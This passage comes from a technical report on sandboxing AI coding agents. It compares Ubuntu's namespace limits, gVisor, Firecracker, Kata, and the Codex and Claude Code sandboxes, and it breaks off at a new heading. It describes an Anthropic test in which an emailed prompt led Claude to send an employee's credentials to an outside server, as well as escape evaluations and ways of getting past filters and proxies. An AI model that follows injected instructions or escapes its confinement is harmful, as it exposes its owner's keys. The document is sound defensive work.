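Ubuntu tried to limit user namespaces to programs that need them. Version 23.10 introduced an optional AppArmor restriction that lets a program create user namespaces only if it has a profile with the `userns` rule. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, wrote profiles for Chrome, Firefox and other affected programs. Ubuntu 24.04 turned the restriction on by default.

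Ubuntu's *Enable unprivileged user namespace restrictions by default* explains that the developers planned no exemption for `bwrap` or for `unshare`, the standard command for creating namespaces, because these launchers can start any program. If they were exempt, a malicious program could restart itself through either one and gain the permission.

This broke other software. OMG! Ubuntu (2024) reported that some programs didn't start and others lost features. Under the restriction, a program may be able to create a user namespace but gets no administrator powers in it, so bubblewrap can't mount anything. In *AppArmor user namespace creation restrictions cause many applications to crash with SIGTRAP*, Rainbolt (2024) advised a developer who shipped his own copy of bubblewrap to install it at a fixed location with its own AppArmor profile, which a harness without administrator rights can't do.

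Chromium's developers met the same problem with test versions, because Ubuntu's profile covers only Chrome's normal installation path. Their instructions list several workarounds. Turning the restriction off removes the protection from the whole machine. A profile for the build directory is narrower, but an attacker who can create a file called `chrome` there can use it too. The instructions recommend the old root helper as the safest choice. Developers who can't install anything have to run Chrome without a sandbox, which the instructions warn against for ordinary browsing.

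The security company Qualys found three ways around the restriction, one of which used busybox, an exempt program that could start a shell. Ubuntu's developers replied in *Understanding AppArmor User Namespace Restriction* that the restriction still helps when an attacker takes over a properly confined program or one that can't start a shell. They also planned to make further hardening the default in later releases.

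Blocking bubblewrap altogether seems the wrong way to reduce the risk to the kernel on a laptop that runs agents, because the likely alternative is running package scripts with all of the owner's access. AppArmor's developers have written a profile that lets `bwrap` create its namespaces but withholds administrator powers from the program inside. An owner who installs this profile can use bubblewrap without giving every package script the same kernel access. Line 9 of the command for the tests and version 12 of Landlock have a similar effect.

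A harness should try to start a small sandbox before it runs any commands. If that fails, it can fall back on Landlock, which needs no namespaces.

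## Separating the program from the host kernel

Seccomp filters, Landlock rules and namespaces all depend on the host kernel to enforce them correctly. The kernel keeps its records of all three in its own memory, so a program that exploits a kernel flaw to write to that memory can remove all three. gVisor, a project that gives sandboxed programs a separate kernel, describes a program confined only by these mechanisms as "only one system call away from host compromise".

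gVisor's *Security Model* uses the 2016 flaw Dirty COW as an example. An attacker could reach it through a file in `/proc` or through `ptrace`, and used several threads to win a race over a page of memory that belonged to the system. A filter that denies `ptrace` closes the second route. The first needs only the calls for opening and writing files, which nearly every program makes.

Filters help more than you would expect from the number of calls they block, because kernel flaws cluster in code that programs seldom use. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) cites research that found only 3 percent of kernel bugs in frequently used code. But a sandbox for varied software can't block much. The paper also cites a study that found a typical Ubuntu 15.04 installation needs 224 system calls and 52 different commands of `ioctl`, the call that controls devices.

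### gVisor's second kernel

gVisor places a second kernel, the Sentry, between the sandboxed program and the host. The Sentry is an ordinary program in Go, a language that prevents most memory errors. It has its own versions of Linux's file systems, network code, process management and signals, and it never passes a program's system call through to the host. If a program calls `getpid` to get its process number, the Sentry finds the number in its own table without making any host call. If a program waits for data from a pipe, the Sentry may make a host call, but a different one from the program's.

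According to shayon.dev, the Sentry implements around 200 system calls and makes about 70 to the host kernel. An attacker therefore has to take over the Sentry and then exploit the host kernel through those calls. The Sentry and the host kernel share no code, so a single flaw is unlikely to exist in both.

A seccomp filter and namespaces also confine the Sentry. The filter is much easier to write than one for an agent's shell, because the Sentry needs the same few host calls whatever program runs inside it.

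By default, gVisor uses seccomp to intercept calls as well. Suppose the tests run in gVisor and Node.js reads `package.json`:

1. Node.js calls `openat`. A seccomp filter traps the call, and the Sentry takes over.
2. The Sentry copies the path and looks it up in its own view of the directories.
3. It opens the file on the host, starting from a directory descriptor that it received when the sandbox started.
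4. It records the open file in the descriptor table that it keeps for Node.js, and returns a number such as 5.
5. Node.js calls `read`. The Sentry reads from the host file and puts the data in Node.js's buffer.

The original `openat` call never runs on the host, so another thread can't change the path between a check and the host kernel's use of it, as it could in Systrace.

The directory descriptor in step 3 comes from the Gofer, a helper process outside the sandbox that provides descriptors only for directories the sandbox may use. Until 2023 the Gofer performed every file operation, much like Ostia's supervisor. gVisor (2023) reports that letting the Sentry open files made `stat` more than twice as fast and cut the running time of realistic workloads by 12 percent. This change requires the Sentry's filter to permit `openat`, and the Sentry needs privileges that override file permissions.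 gVisor now depends more on Linux's file-system isolation to contain a compromised Sentry. An option described in gVisor's *Filesystem* restores the stricter arrangement.

A separate kernel doesn't protect files that the launcher exposes to the sandbox. gVisor's quick test command, `runsc do`, gives the sandbox read-only access to the host's whole file system by default. If the owner ran the tests this way, a package script could read the SSH keys without attacking either kernel.

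Programs also fail if they need a Linux feature that the Sentry lacks. gVisor's developers have had to sort through tens of thousands of software-engineering cases to find such problems. They look for causes such as missing entries in `/proc`, differences in file-system behaviour, and races in the program itself that slower system calls make more likely.

### Firecracker's guest kernel

A virtual machine runs a complete guest kernel, usually an ordinary build of Linux, and the sandboxed program makes its system calls to that kernel. Processor features keep the guest's memory separate from the host's. When the guest uses a device, the processor suspends the guest and returns control to KVM, the part of the host's Linux kernel that manages virtual machines. KVM passes the request to a virtual machine monitor (VMM), a host program that imitates the device. An attacker who has taken over the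 guest kernel must still exploit a flaw in KVM, the VMM or the processor to reach the host.

The VMM can itself be a large target for attackers. The widely used QEMU has more than 1.4 million lines of code and emulates over 40 devices. Amazon wrote Firecracker to run small pieces of customers' code on shared servers, and left out everything this work didn't need. It has about 50,000 lines of Rust and emulates only network cards, disks, serial ports and part of a keyboard controller. People call such a stripped-down virtual machine a microVM.

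Firecracker also comes with a launcher, the "jailer", which confines the VMM before the guest starts. It gives the VMM a nearly empty root directory, separate namespaces, and a seccomp filter that permits 24 system calls and 30 `ioctl` commands. A guest that exploits a bug in Firecracker is therefore still inside a process sandbox.

A file read takes a different route here:

1. Node.js calls `openat`, and the guest kernel finds the file in a file system on its virtual disk.
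2. Node.js calls `read`. If the guest kernel already has the contents in memory, it copies them to Node.js's buffer, and the request never reaches the host.
3. Otherwise, the guest kernel places a request for certain disk blocks in memory that it shares with Firecracker, and signals the virtual disk.
4. Firecracker reads those blocks from the disk image, which is an ordinary file on the host, and puts them in the guest's memory.
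5. The guest kernel copies the data to Node.js's buffer.

Agache and colleagues chose virtual disks over shared directories for security, because file systems are large and complex and a virtual disk exposes much less of the host kernel's code. But the host receives only block numbers, so a Landlock rule on the host can't allow `package.json` and deny `.env` in the same disk image.

The project directory is also on the laptop, not in the image, so a harness using Firecracker has to copy the project in and the changes back out. This is inconvenient, but it lets the harness reject a new Git hook. *Tracekit Box* (2026), a system that gives each agent job its own Firecracker microVM, decides file by file which changes to return.

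### Kata Containers and shared directories

Kata Containers runs ordinary container images inside lightweight virtual machines. It creates one virtual machine for each pod, the group of containers that Kubernetes manages as a unit, so the containers in a pod share a guest kernel. Operators can choose among four virtual machine monitors, including QEMU and Firecracker.

With any of these hypervisors except Firecracker, Kata can share a host directory through virtio-fs. The guest kernel then requests files instead of disk blocks. According to Kata's *Storage* document, one `virtiofsd` process runs on the host for each virtual machine. To read `package.json`, the guest kernel sends a request to `virtiofsd`, which reads the file on the host and returns the contents.

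This suits a project on a laptop because no one has to copy files back and forth. It also lets the guest attack `virtiofsd` and, through it, the host's file-system code, a risk Firecracker's designers wanted to avoid. The owner can reduce the risk by sharing only the project and confining `virtiofsd` as tightly as the jailer confines Firecracker.

### What a separate kernel costs

Published figures come from different machines, so they can't be used to rank the tools precisely. Agache and colleagues measured Firecracker on a 48-core server in 2020. Recent figures for gVisor come from Wang and Zheng's comparison of sandboxes and from *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes agents deployed in healthcare.

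| | gVisor (2026) | Firecracker (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up | About 200 ms | Less than 125 ms |
| Files | Sequential reads 20 to 40 percent slower | Small random reads at 52 MB/s, on a disk capable of 1 GB/s |
| Network | 2 to 5 ms more to open a TCP connection | About 15 Gb/s, compared with 44 Gb/s without a virtual machine |

Firecracker's start-up time depends on a guest kernel with almost no drivers. The standard Ubuntu kernel added 900 ms. LWN also gives about 12 ms for starting the Firecracker process, before the guest boots. Wang and Zheng list about 100 ms and *Tracekit Box* gives the low hundreds of milliseconds, so start-up times don't seem to have changed much since 2020.

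The slow disk reads came from a version of Firecracker that handled one request at a time. Its developers planned to fix this, so the result may not apply to current versions. Firecracker used about 3 MB of memory per virtual machine, beyond the memory assigned to the guest, compared with about 131 MB for QEMU. Kata's start-up time and memory use therefore depend heavily on the chosen VMM. Kata's documentation ranks its built-in VMM, Dragonball, as the fastest to start but gives no times.

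gVisor slows programs down mainly when they make many system calls. gVisor's *Performance Guide* reports no added cost for pure computation, though its charts mostly used an older and slower way of intercepting calls. *Caging the Agents* considers the slower file access unimportant because the model's own work doesn't have to wait for file operations. That is less reassuring for `npm install`, which creates thousands of small files while the model waits for the result. A measurement of sequential reads says little about that work.

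Operators can hide the start-up time. Amazon keeps a few microVMs already booted. Because each takes 125 ms to boot, it needs one spare for every eight it creates per second. A platform can also boot a microVM once, install a project's dependencies, save the microVM's state and restore copies within milliseconds.

### Process sandbox or microVM for an agent

Wang and Zheng argue for process sandboxes on a developer's own machine because developers would notice a delay of several hundred milliseconds before each short command, and many lack unrestricted administrator rights. Their threat model includes hostile package scripts but excludes kernel flaws.

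The shayon.dev essay makes a similar distinction. It recommends gVisor or microVMs for servers that run code from many customers, since one customer may try to break out and attack another. It describes the threat on a laptop as an agent that is "mostly helpful but occasionally careless or confused". Rules about files and network access catch the usual accidents, such as reading a key or writing outside the project, though the essay notes that a determined attacker might get past them by exploiting a flaw to gain administrator rights.

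Fedora Magazine recommends microVMs for coding agents on a laptop, because recent kernel flaws have let ordinary users become root. *Tracekit Box* also rejects containers because they share the host's kernel. Both choices assume that code in the sandbox may attack the kernel. A hostile package could contain such an attack, or a manipulated model could write one.

The likelihood of such an attack depends partly on how hard kernel flaws are to find and exploit. If the work takes a rare expert weeks, an attacker has little reason to use the result against one developer's laptop. A model that can do the same work cheaply removes much of that protection. Researchers have begun testing frontier models' ability to escape from containers, in a 2026 evaluation by Marchand and colleagues that *Airlock* cites.

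MicroVMs may not be enough against such a model either. *Airlock* also cites an August 2026 post by the security company Trail of Bits titled "VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents". Fedora Magazine warns that a microVM isn't a perfect boundary, and advises running software that might be dangerous in a full virtual machine or one in the cloud. gVisor's developers point out that some of the device code supporting a virtual machine runs in the host kernel and can be more complex than a simple system call. Whether a particular virtual machine is safer than gVisor depends on how much host code each exposes.

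Start-up time matters less for microVMs if a harness boots one for a whole session and runs each command in a process sandbox inside it. The sandboxes separate the installation from the tests. The guest kernel can also be newer than the laptop's, so an owner whose host still runs Linux 6.1 could use a guest kernel with the Landlock version that protects the SSH agent's socket.

Setting up a microVM so that ordinary development still works is harder. *SideKernel* (2026) tested five microVM sandboxes for coding agents on macOS against 23 things a developer might need. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes passed 19 tests, while SmolVM, Microsandbox and Shuru passed 12. SideKernel's developers designed the benchmark, and some of the other tools target different uses, so the scores shouldn't serve as a general ranking. Still, even the two highest-scoring sandboxes did not pass four of the tests, so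 developers using them would probably run into some limitations.

Combining a process sandbox with virtualization seems worth the trouble for an agent that works unattended on a laptop with valuable keys. A process sandbox alone stops a script that only looks for `~/.ssh`, but the owner can't rule out that some package will try to exploit the kernel. Where virtualization isn't available, a process sandbox is still far better than running the script with the owner's full access.

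### What the owner puts inside

Fedora Magazine's example configuration mounts the whole project in the microVM with write access. It also mounts a volume with the agent's login credentials and sets no limits on which servers the microVM can contact. A hostile package script could send those credentials to an attacker without exploiting any kernel. It could also add a Git hook to the project, and the hook would later run on the laptop itself.

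The owner therefore has to make the same choices about files and network access as with bubblewrap.

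## How coding agents are sandboxed today

Most developers use the sandbox that comes with their coding agent and never write a bubblewrap command or a Landlock ruleset themselves, so the sandbox's default settings determine what a hostile package can reach. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both run commands on the developer's laptop, and on Linux they use bubblewrap to confine those commands.

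Codex restricts commands in the developer's existing environment instead of running them in a container or virtual machine. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*, published in November 2026, explains that many developers treat their laptop as a personal development environment that they change whenever they like. Reproducing that environment in a container takes work, and some tasks still depend on tools outside the container.

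### One command through the Codex sandbox

Suppose the model asks to run `npm test` in the project directory. On Linux, Codex handles the request like this:

1. Codex, which is the harness, consults its approval policy. Under the usual policy, `on-request`, it doesn't ask the owner about a command that can run inside the sandbox.
2. It passes the command and the sandbox rules to a helper program called `codex-linux-sandbox`.
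3. The helper looks for bubblewrap. According to OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox*, it prefers the first `bwrap` on the search path that is outside the current directory. Otherwise, a package could place its own program called `bwrap` in the project, and the helper might run it without any restrictions.
4. Bubblewrap mounts the whole file system read-only and then mounts the project and the temporary directories as writable. It mounts `.git` and `.codex` inside the project read-only again, and gives the command its own PID namespace.
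5. Inside this restricted view, the helper sets the `no_new_privs` flag and installs a seccomp filter that blocks network access. Installing the filter last keeps it from interfering with bubblewrap's own preparations.
6. The helper executes the command.

The shell, Node.js and any package scripts inherit the sandbox's restrictions. OpenAI emphasises that Codex sandboxes every command from the start, so a command can't launch an unrestricted process before the restrictions apply.

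Step 4 handles two awkward cases. In some Git setups, `.git` is a file that points to a directory elsewhere, and Codex makes that directory read-only too. If the project has no `.codex` directory, bubblewrap mounts `/dev/null` under that name so that a script can't create one.

Codex used to restrict file access with Landlock and network access with seccomp, as Willison (2025) described in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*. Landlock can't make an exception inside a directory where it allows writing, so it is poorly suited to protecting `.git` in a writable project. Codex switched to bubblewrap in version 0.115 but still uses Landlock on machines where bubblewrap doesn't work. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, Codex refuses combinations of file rules that this fallback can't enforce.

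### When the sandbox blocks a command

The kernel returns an ordinary error to a blocked program. For example, if the tests try to write to the owner's home directory, the write fails with a "read-only file system" error. The command may then fail, and Codex returns the command's output to the model.

Under the `on-request` approval policy, Codex can ask the owner for permission to go beyond the sandbox. Under `never`, it doesn't ask, and the model has to find a solution within the existing limits. Permission profiles, which are Codex's named sets of rules for commands, don't apply to a command that the owner has approved to run outside them. An approved `npm install` and every package script it starts may therefore run with all of the owner's access.

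The owner can also let another model review these requests. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a reviewer that looks for data theft, attempts to find credentials, lasting changes that weaken security, and destructive actions. It rejects requests it considers critical risks, and allows a high-risk request only if the user has sufficiently authorised the action and no rule forbids it. If the review fails or takes too long, the command doesn't run. Actions that stay inside the sandbox don't go to the reviewer.

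### What Codex allows by default

The defaults for a Git project have three parts, and OpenAI gives a reason for each:

| Default | Reason | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Commands can write in the project, but not to `.git` or `.codex` | Codex can edit code without asking about every change, but can't directly plant a Git hook or change its own configuration | A script can still alter other code that the owner later runs |
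| Commands can read nearly everything the owner can | Compilers and build tools need libraries and settings from outside the project | Files that contain keys remain readable |
| Commands have no network access | A script can't upload what it reads | Commands can't download dependencies |

Broad read access is tolerable only while the network is off, but in the running example the owner must turn it on for the first command, `npm install`.

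A custom profile can protect the SSH keys in that case:

```toml
default_permissions = "npm-project"

[features.network_proxy]
enabled = true

[permissions.npm-project]
extends = ":workspace"

[permissions.npm-project.filesystem]
"~/.ssh" = "deny"

[permissions.npm-project.network]
enabled = true

[permissions.npm-project.network.domains]
"registry.npmjs.org" = "allow"
```

The profile starts from the built-in rules for a project, denies reads of the keys and lets commands contact the registry. The second block is easy to overlook, but OpenAI warns that commands get unrestricted network access if the network is on and the proxy is off. The owner also has to move npm's cache to a temporary directory, because the home directory stays read-only.

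The proxy reduces the risk of DNS rebinding by blocking host names that resolve to private addresses, but it doesn't eliminate the risk because, unlike Sandlock, it doesn't pin the addresses. The processes that carry traffic between the sandbox and the proxy also need protection, because they run under the same user account as the sandboxed command. According to OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox*, developers made the memory of these processes harder for other programs to inspect in April 2026. They also extended the seccomp deny list to include two system calls for reading and writing another process's memory.

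OpenAI's cloud version of Codex installs dependencies in a setup phase with network access, then runs the agent offline unless the owner turns access on. Codex removes any secrets configured for setup before the agent starts. A hostile installation script can still steal those secrets during setup, but it can't reach the owner's laptop or the SSH keys on it.

### Claude Code and its egress proxy

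Claude Code's sandbox applies to the commands that the model runs through Bash. The owner turns it on with the `/sandbox` command and can choose a mode in which sandboxed commands run without approval. By default, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, commands can read almost the whole computer, including `~/.ssh`, but can write only in the working directory. They can't change Claude Code's settings files.

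Claude Code's network control suits `npm install` better than Codex's default does. The sandboxed command has no direct connection to the internet. A small relay program, `socat`, passes its traffic through a local socket to an egress proxy outside the sandbox. When npm requests `registry.npmjs.org`, which isn't on the proxy's list of allowed domains, Claude Code asks the owner whether to allow it. If the owner agrees, the proxy makes the connection, and the installation can reach the domain it needs without leaving the sandbox.

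By default the proxy doesn't decrypt traffic, so it has to rely on the host name that the program supplies. Anthropic warns that a hostile program might use domain fronting, in which it names a permitted host to the proxy but reaches a different one behind the same service. An organisation can substitute its own proxy that decrypts and inspects requests, as Sandlock's local proxy does.

Even when a host name is accurate, the proxy can infer little from it about what a program will do there. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* argues that people should treat allowing a domain as allowing everything a program can do there. A package script could therefore use an attacker's token to upload the readable SSH key to the registry.

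These settings close that route by hiding the key:

```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
    "filesystem": { "denyRead": ["~/"], "allowRead": ["."] },
    "network": { "allowedDomains": ["registry.npmjs.org"] }
  }
}
```

They belong in the project's settings file, where `.` refers to the project. If the owner installed Node.js in the home directory, that location needs an exception too. Files inside the project, such as `.env`, remain readable, and their contents could still be sent out through the registry.

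The settings also change what Claude Code does when the sandbox is unavailable or blocks a command. By default, if a required package such as bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without a sandbox. With `failIfUnavailable`, it won't start. The default settings also let the model retry a blocked command outside the sandbox if the owner approves. The third setting removes this option, although commands the owner has specifically excluded from the sandbox still run outside it.

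On Linux, Claude Code can use an optional seccomp filter to block local sockets. Without it, a package script that can't read the SSH key may still be able to use the SSH agent, because a read-only mount doesn't stop a program from connecting to a socket. An owner who wants to protect both the key and the agent can check that Claude Code lists the filter as available.

Some common development tools fail in the sandbox. The test runner Jest can hang because it uses Watchman, a file-watching program that doesn't work there, so the documentation suggests running `jest --no-watchman`. Docker commands don't work either, and the documentation suggests running them outside the sandbox. That exception is safer if kept narrow, because a program with access to Docker's control socket effectively controls the host.

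GitLab uses Anthropic's sandbox software for its own agents but chose a stricter default, which blocks reads of `~/.ssh`. Like Claude Code, GitLab runs the agent without the sandbox if the sandbox can't start, and it logs a warning. GitLab 19.6 added a setting that makes the job fail instead. This setting checks for the sandbox program in the job, so GitLab cannot guarantee isolation if a project supplies its own copy of that program.

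### Why sandboxes reduce the need for approval prompts

Claude Code originally asked for permission before it wrote a file, ran most commands or used the network. Anthropic's usage data showed that people approved about 93 percent of these requests. Most of the requests may have been harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But someone who approves nearly every request soon has little reason to read the next one closely, and Anthropic reports that people paid less attention as they saw more prompts. NVIDIA also warns about the habit of approving requests without reading them closely.

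A sandbox can replace many of the approvals a coding agent asks its owner for. If a test can't write outside the project or contact another machine, the owner doesn't have to approve each run. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84 percent.

Anthropic measured this reduction in its own staff's use of Claude Code. The announcement omits the number of participants, the length of the comparison and the kinds of tasks they did. Anthropic's staff may also configure the sandbox better than a new user would. The figure is good evidence that the sandbox reduces interruptions, but it doesn't measure how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped or whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully.

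Permission prompts and sandboxes can only partly replace each other. The prompt for `npm test` shows the owner the command but not what the packages will do. A sandbox limits what the packages can do, but it can't determine whether the owner wants a particular package or is willing to contact a new server, so someone still has to decide. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring.

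Another way to reduce approval prompts is to let a model judge the actions, as Codex's reviewer and Claude Code's auto mode do. Anthropic reports that auto mode catches about 83 percent of "overeager" actions before they run. Willison (2026), in *External sandboxes for coding agents*, considers these checks useful but notes that they depend on a model judging each action correctly, while a sandbox doesn't. He thinks this dependence matters more for small or inexpensive models, which make more mistakes and are easier to manipulate.

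In an internal test at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher persuaded an employee by email to paste a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine setup instructions, but one step told the model to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, the model's defences had little basis for flagging it as suspicious. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and network traffic would work in such a case.

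Claude Code's default sandbox would have provided half of that protection. It leaves the credentials file readable, so the only safeguard would be the network prompt, which would go to the employee who had already trusted the email. Blocking reads of credential files in advance works even if that employee approves the connection.

### OpenShell and nono

NVIDIA's OpenShell and the open-source tool nono apply kernel restrictions to the agent itself, whereas Codex and Claude Code mainly restrict the commands the agent runs.

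According to NVIDIA's *What is the best coding agent sandbox that supports kernel-level process isolation?* (2026), a promotional page, OpenShell uses Landlock to limit an agent to the directories a policy lists for reading and writing. The policy can require a particular version of Landlock or accept the best the kernel offers. OpenShell also uses a seccomp filter to block system calls that could help the agent gain privileges, and runs the agent under an account without administrator rights.

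Nono uses Landlock too. Its developers have added separate permissions for each tool call, which end when the call finishes. This could give `npm install` access to the registry and the tests no access at all. According to Help Net Security's *Nono*, the tool also keeps credentials out of the sandbox. A program receives a stand-in for a password or access token and sends it with its request. A proxy outside the sandbox replaces the stand-in with the real credential only if the request goes to an approved service. A hostile script can't steal the real credential, though it might still misuse the service while its permission lasts.

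| | Codex | Claude Code | OpenShell | nono |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism on Linux | Bubblewrap and seccomp, with Landlock as a fallback | Bubblewrap, with an optional seccomp filter for local sockets | Landlock and seccomp | Landlock |
| Default reads | Nearly everything the owner can read | Nearly everything the owner can read | Only directories in the policy | Depends on the policy |
| Default writes | Project and temporary directories, except protected configuration | Working directory, except protected configuration | Only directories in the policy | Depends on the policy |
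| Network control | Off, with an optional proxy for permitted domains | Proxy that asks about each new domain | Not part of NVIDIA's description | Limits for each tool call, with a proxy for credentials |
| What remains outside | Codex, MCP servers, app connectors, browser tools and approved exceptions | Claude Code, its file-editing tools, MCP servers, screen control and approved exceptions | No outside process named; the agent is inside | The credential proxy; the agent is inside |

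The last row shows a disagreement about whether the agent itself should run inside the sandbox. Willison prefers to keep it outside and send only its commands in, so that the agent can't change itself or its immediate surroundings and the boundary is easier to audit. But file-editing tools and MCP servers then also run outside the sandbox unless the developer redirects them.

Anthropic tried running the agent both inside and outside a virtual machine in Claude Cowork, its product for general office work. At first the agent ran inside, where no outside process could grant it an exception. But the agent couldn't run at all when the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved it outside and kept only its code execution inside. Anthropic considers the loss of security small because the virtual machine still controls what that code can reach.

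Developers have fixed flaws that researchers and users found in sandboxes of this kind. Whatever enforces the rules must be outside the program it confines, a lesson from Janus that still applies.

### The defaults against NVIDIA's list

The NVIDIA red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, divides its guidance into required and recommended controls. The table compares these with the controls that Codex and Claude Code apply on a laptop, with Claude Code's sandbox turned on and no custom settings.

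| NVIDIA's control | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| **Required:** network access only to known, trusted places | Yes, because it is off | Yes, once the owner has judged each domain |
| **Required:** no writes outside the project | Yes, apart from temporary directories | Yes |
| **Required:** no agent changes to configuration files, even with approval | Partly; an approved exception can bypass the protection | Partly; an approved exception can bypass the protection |
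| **Recommended:** no reads outside the project | No | No |
| **Recommended:** a sandbox around the whole development environment | No, only around commands | No, only around Bash commands |
| **Recommended:** a separate kernel | No | No |
| **Recommended:** fresh approval for every exception | Asks the owner by default | Partly; an approved domain stays on the list |
| **Recommended:** secrets kept out of the agent's environment | No, files with API keys remain readable | No, commands also inherit credentials in environment variables |
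| **Recommended:** regular removal of old code and secrets from the sandbox | No, commands use the owner's existing files | No, commands use the owner's existing files |

Both products meet the first two requirements almost completely. They fall short of the third, in which NVIDIA wants configuration files to be off limits unless the owner edits them by hand. Even without an approved exception, the protection has gaps, because a project may contain configuration for several agents and editors, and each product mainly protects its own. A script confined by one agent's sandbox could therefore leave instructions for another agent.

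The products follow few of the recommendations, mostly on purpose. Broad read access and direct use of the owner's files let the sandbox work with existing tools. Claude Code's developers also offer the same sandbox software separately, for wrapping the entire program, and Codex lets the owner block reads outside the project, but the owner has to know that these options exist.

NVIDIA advises asking for approval of every exception, but it also warns that approving can become a habit. If Claude Code asked about the registry each time npm connected to it, the owner would soon approve without looking. The guidance partly resolves this conflict by recommending a narrow list of permitted destinations and requiring approval only for others. It also suggests that an organisation maintain a list of forbidden files and destinations that no individual approval can override. Similarly, OpenAI says its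 internal policy for Codex allows expected destinations, blocks some others outright and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

Blocking reads of the SSH keys takes one rule in either product. Restricting all reads outside the project takes more work because the owner has to identify every tool and library the commands need.

### Comparisons by outsiders

Most published evidence about these products comes from the companies that make them. Agent Safehouse examined Codex's source code and found separate components for the Linux sandbox, the network proxy and the protection of Codex's own process. This matches OpenAI's description. A source code review can confirm which mechanisms a product uses, but not how well they resist a determined attacker.

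*Sandboxing AI Coding Agents* (Amiet, 2026), written for the security company Kudelski, compares nono and OpenShell with Docker Sandboxes and Microsandbox. Its title lists these four products but not the built-in sandboxes of Codex and Claude Code, which many developers will encounter first.

An owner could test each product by installing a harmless package that imitates a hostile one. Its installation script would try to read a fake SSH key, contact the SSH agent, write a Git hook, change another coding agent's configuration and send the fake key to a test server. The owner should run the test twice, first with the default settings and then with whatever extra access `npm install` needs, because the second run reflects everyday use.

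## What operating-system rules cannot decide for an agent

A sandbox can enforce all its rules correctly and still permit a harmful action, because the kernel checks what operation a program requests, not its purpose. Suppose the owner asks the agent to report a bug, and the policy lets it contact GitHub. A program in the sandbox calls `write` with descriptor 7, the address of a buffer and a length of 900 bytes. The kernel can determine that descriptor 7 is a socket connected to a permitted server, but not whether the 900 bytes are a bug report or a private key. A check deeper in the kernel, such as Landlock's, has the same problem, because programs normally encrypt such data before passing it to the kernel.

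A proxy that decrypts traffic can read the bytes but may still be unable to determine whether sending them is harmful. A private key in its usual format is easy to recognise, but a script can encode the key before sending it. Other actions are harmful only in some contexts. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a banking example in which a call to a tool named `send_money` is correct if the user asked for a refund, but theft if the user asked for an inbox summary.

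*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) separates confinement, which ensures that an agent's effects can leave its environment only through a monitor, from authorisation, which is deciding which effects the monitor should release. A sandbox can provide confinement whatever the agent does, but authorisation depends on the user's task, and system calls don't contain that information.

### Data sent through a permitted service

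In the running example, the tests may need an access token from the project's `.env` file. If the policy permits both reading that file and connecting to GitHub, a hostile package script can post the token to a repository that the attacker controls. Each additional service the policy permits makes such leaks easier. GitLab warns that an agent that takes over a permitted service can also use that service's own connections.

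One remedy is to permit fewer kinds of request, as Sandlock's local proxy can. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describes a similar proxy and gives an example that refuses everything except `GET`, the method for fetching a page. This stops the script from posting the token, but also stops the agent from reporting the bug. The script can still put the token in the address of a `GET` request, so the rule fails if the attacker can see which addresses the service receives.

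Another remedy is a rule that depends on what the agent did earlier. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* describes a sandbox from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that supports such rules. It uses Seatbelt, the sandbox built into macOS, to leave the agent only four ways to act outside the sandbox: a shell interpreter, a Python interpreter, a broker for MCP servers and a network gateway. A policy engine checks each action by these four components before it happens and denies anything that no rule permits. All four record events in one shared history, so a rule can block outgoing web requests once the agent has read a file from a directory of customer data, whether it used a shell command or a Python script.

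A similar rule for `.env` would stop the hostile script from posting the token after reading it. It would also stop the agent from reporting a bug after any test that had legitimately read the file, because the history records that the file was read but not whether the report contains the token. The owner could run the tests and write the report in separate sessions, though this would be less convenient.

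The history also omits reads of any file to which the owner grants the agent direct access. The operating system enforces that permission. Node.js opens files through ordinary system calls, so a project that runs on it would probably need direct access to its own directory. The rule about `.env` would then have no event to act on. Strands Box is a preview that runs only on Macs with Apple's processors, though AWS plans a Linux version.

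According to AWS, rules in its policy language, Dogwood, can refer to past actions and their outcomes. One example permits `git push` only after the tests have passed. This blocks a push by an agent that forgot to run them. A hostile package is harder to guard against because it can make the test command report success without testing anything. InfoQ (2026) reports that AWS also plans rules about what must eventually happen, and rules for groups of agents that hand work to each other.

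### A dependency that the editor runs later

A sandbox's restrictions end when its processes exit, but the files those processes wrote remain. OpenAI gives an example involving Prettier, a code formatter. Codex's default rules let commands write in the project, so they would allow an agent to add malicious code to `node_modules/prettier`. Git usually ignores `node_modules`, so `git status` may not list the change. If the owner's editor runs that copy of Prettier on every save, the next save executes the malicious code outside the sandbox, where it can read the owner's SSH keys.

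OpenAI relies on training and alignment to help the model use its access as the user intends. That may stop a model from tampering with Prettier, but not a package script, which can make the same change during `npm install` without the model's involvement.

The harness can make `node_modules` read-only while the tests run, but installation has to write there, and during installation any package's script can alter any other package. Afterwards, the harness could delete the directory and reinstall everything with scripts turned off. npm would check each package against its hash in `package-lock.json`, so the reinstall would restore the published version of Prettier, but it would also bring back the hostile package's own code. A script could also have altered the lock file, although that change would appear in `git diff`.

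NVIDIA's advice to sandbox the whole development environment covers more of the problem. The altered Prettier would then run inside the editor's sandbox and couldn't read the keys if that sandbox hides them. It could still change the source code, which may later run on a build server or a customer's computer, where the owner's sandbox can't control what it does.

### A valid credential used for the wrong purpose

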